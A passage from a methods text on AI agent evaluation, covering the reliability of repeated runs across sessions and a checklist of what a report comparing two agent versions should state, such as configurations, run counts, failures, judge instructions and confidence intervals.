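Like the ICC, split-half reliability is high when tasks differ a lot, so it doesn't show that an agent is consistent. It also misses anything that affects both halves alike, such as a slow server. Comparing separate sessions is a stricter check. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the number of successful runs per task correlated at .92 between two sessions. Much of that agreement came from tasks far too hard for the agent, which failed all eight attempts at 83 of the 128 tasks.

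### What to report

Mustahsan and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" that lists an agent's settings, the number of trials, the scoring rules and known limitations. For others to check a comparison of two versions, a report should state:

- how the evaluator chose the tasks, how many there were, and which ones share a website, calendar or other resource;
- the full configuration of each version, including the dated model name and the temperature;
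- the number of runs per task and version, when they took place and in what order, since runs launched together may be correlated, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns;
- how many runs failed or dropped out, and whether the scores include them;
- the exact formula for the similarity score, and the model and instructions of any judge;
- how the evaluator combined the scores, with any weights;
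- the confidence interval, the method and resampling unit behind it, and whether it covers only these tasks or others like them;
- the equivalence margin, the planned sample size and the number of comparisons, and whether the evaluator fixed them in advance;
- W, X and D for every task, with the traces if privacy allows.
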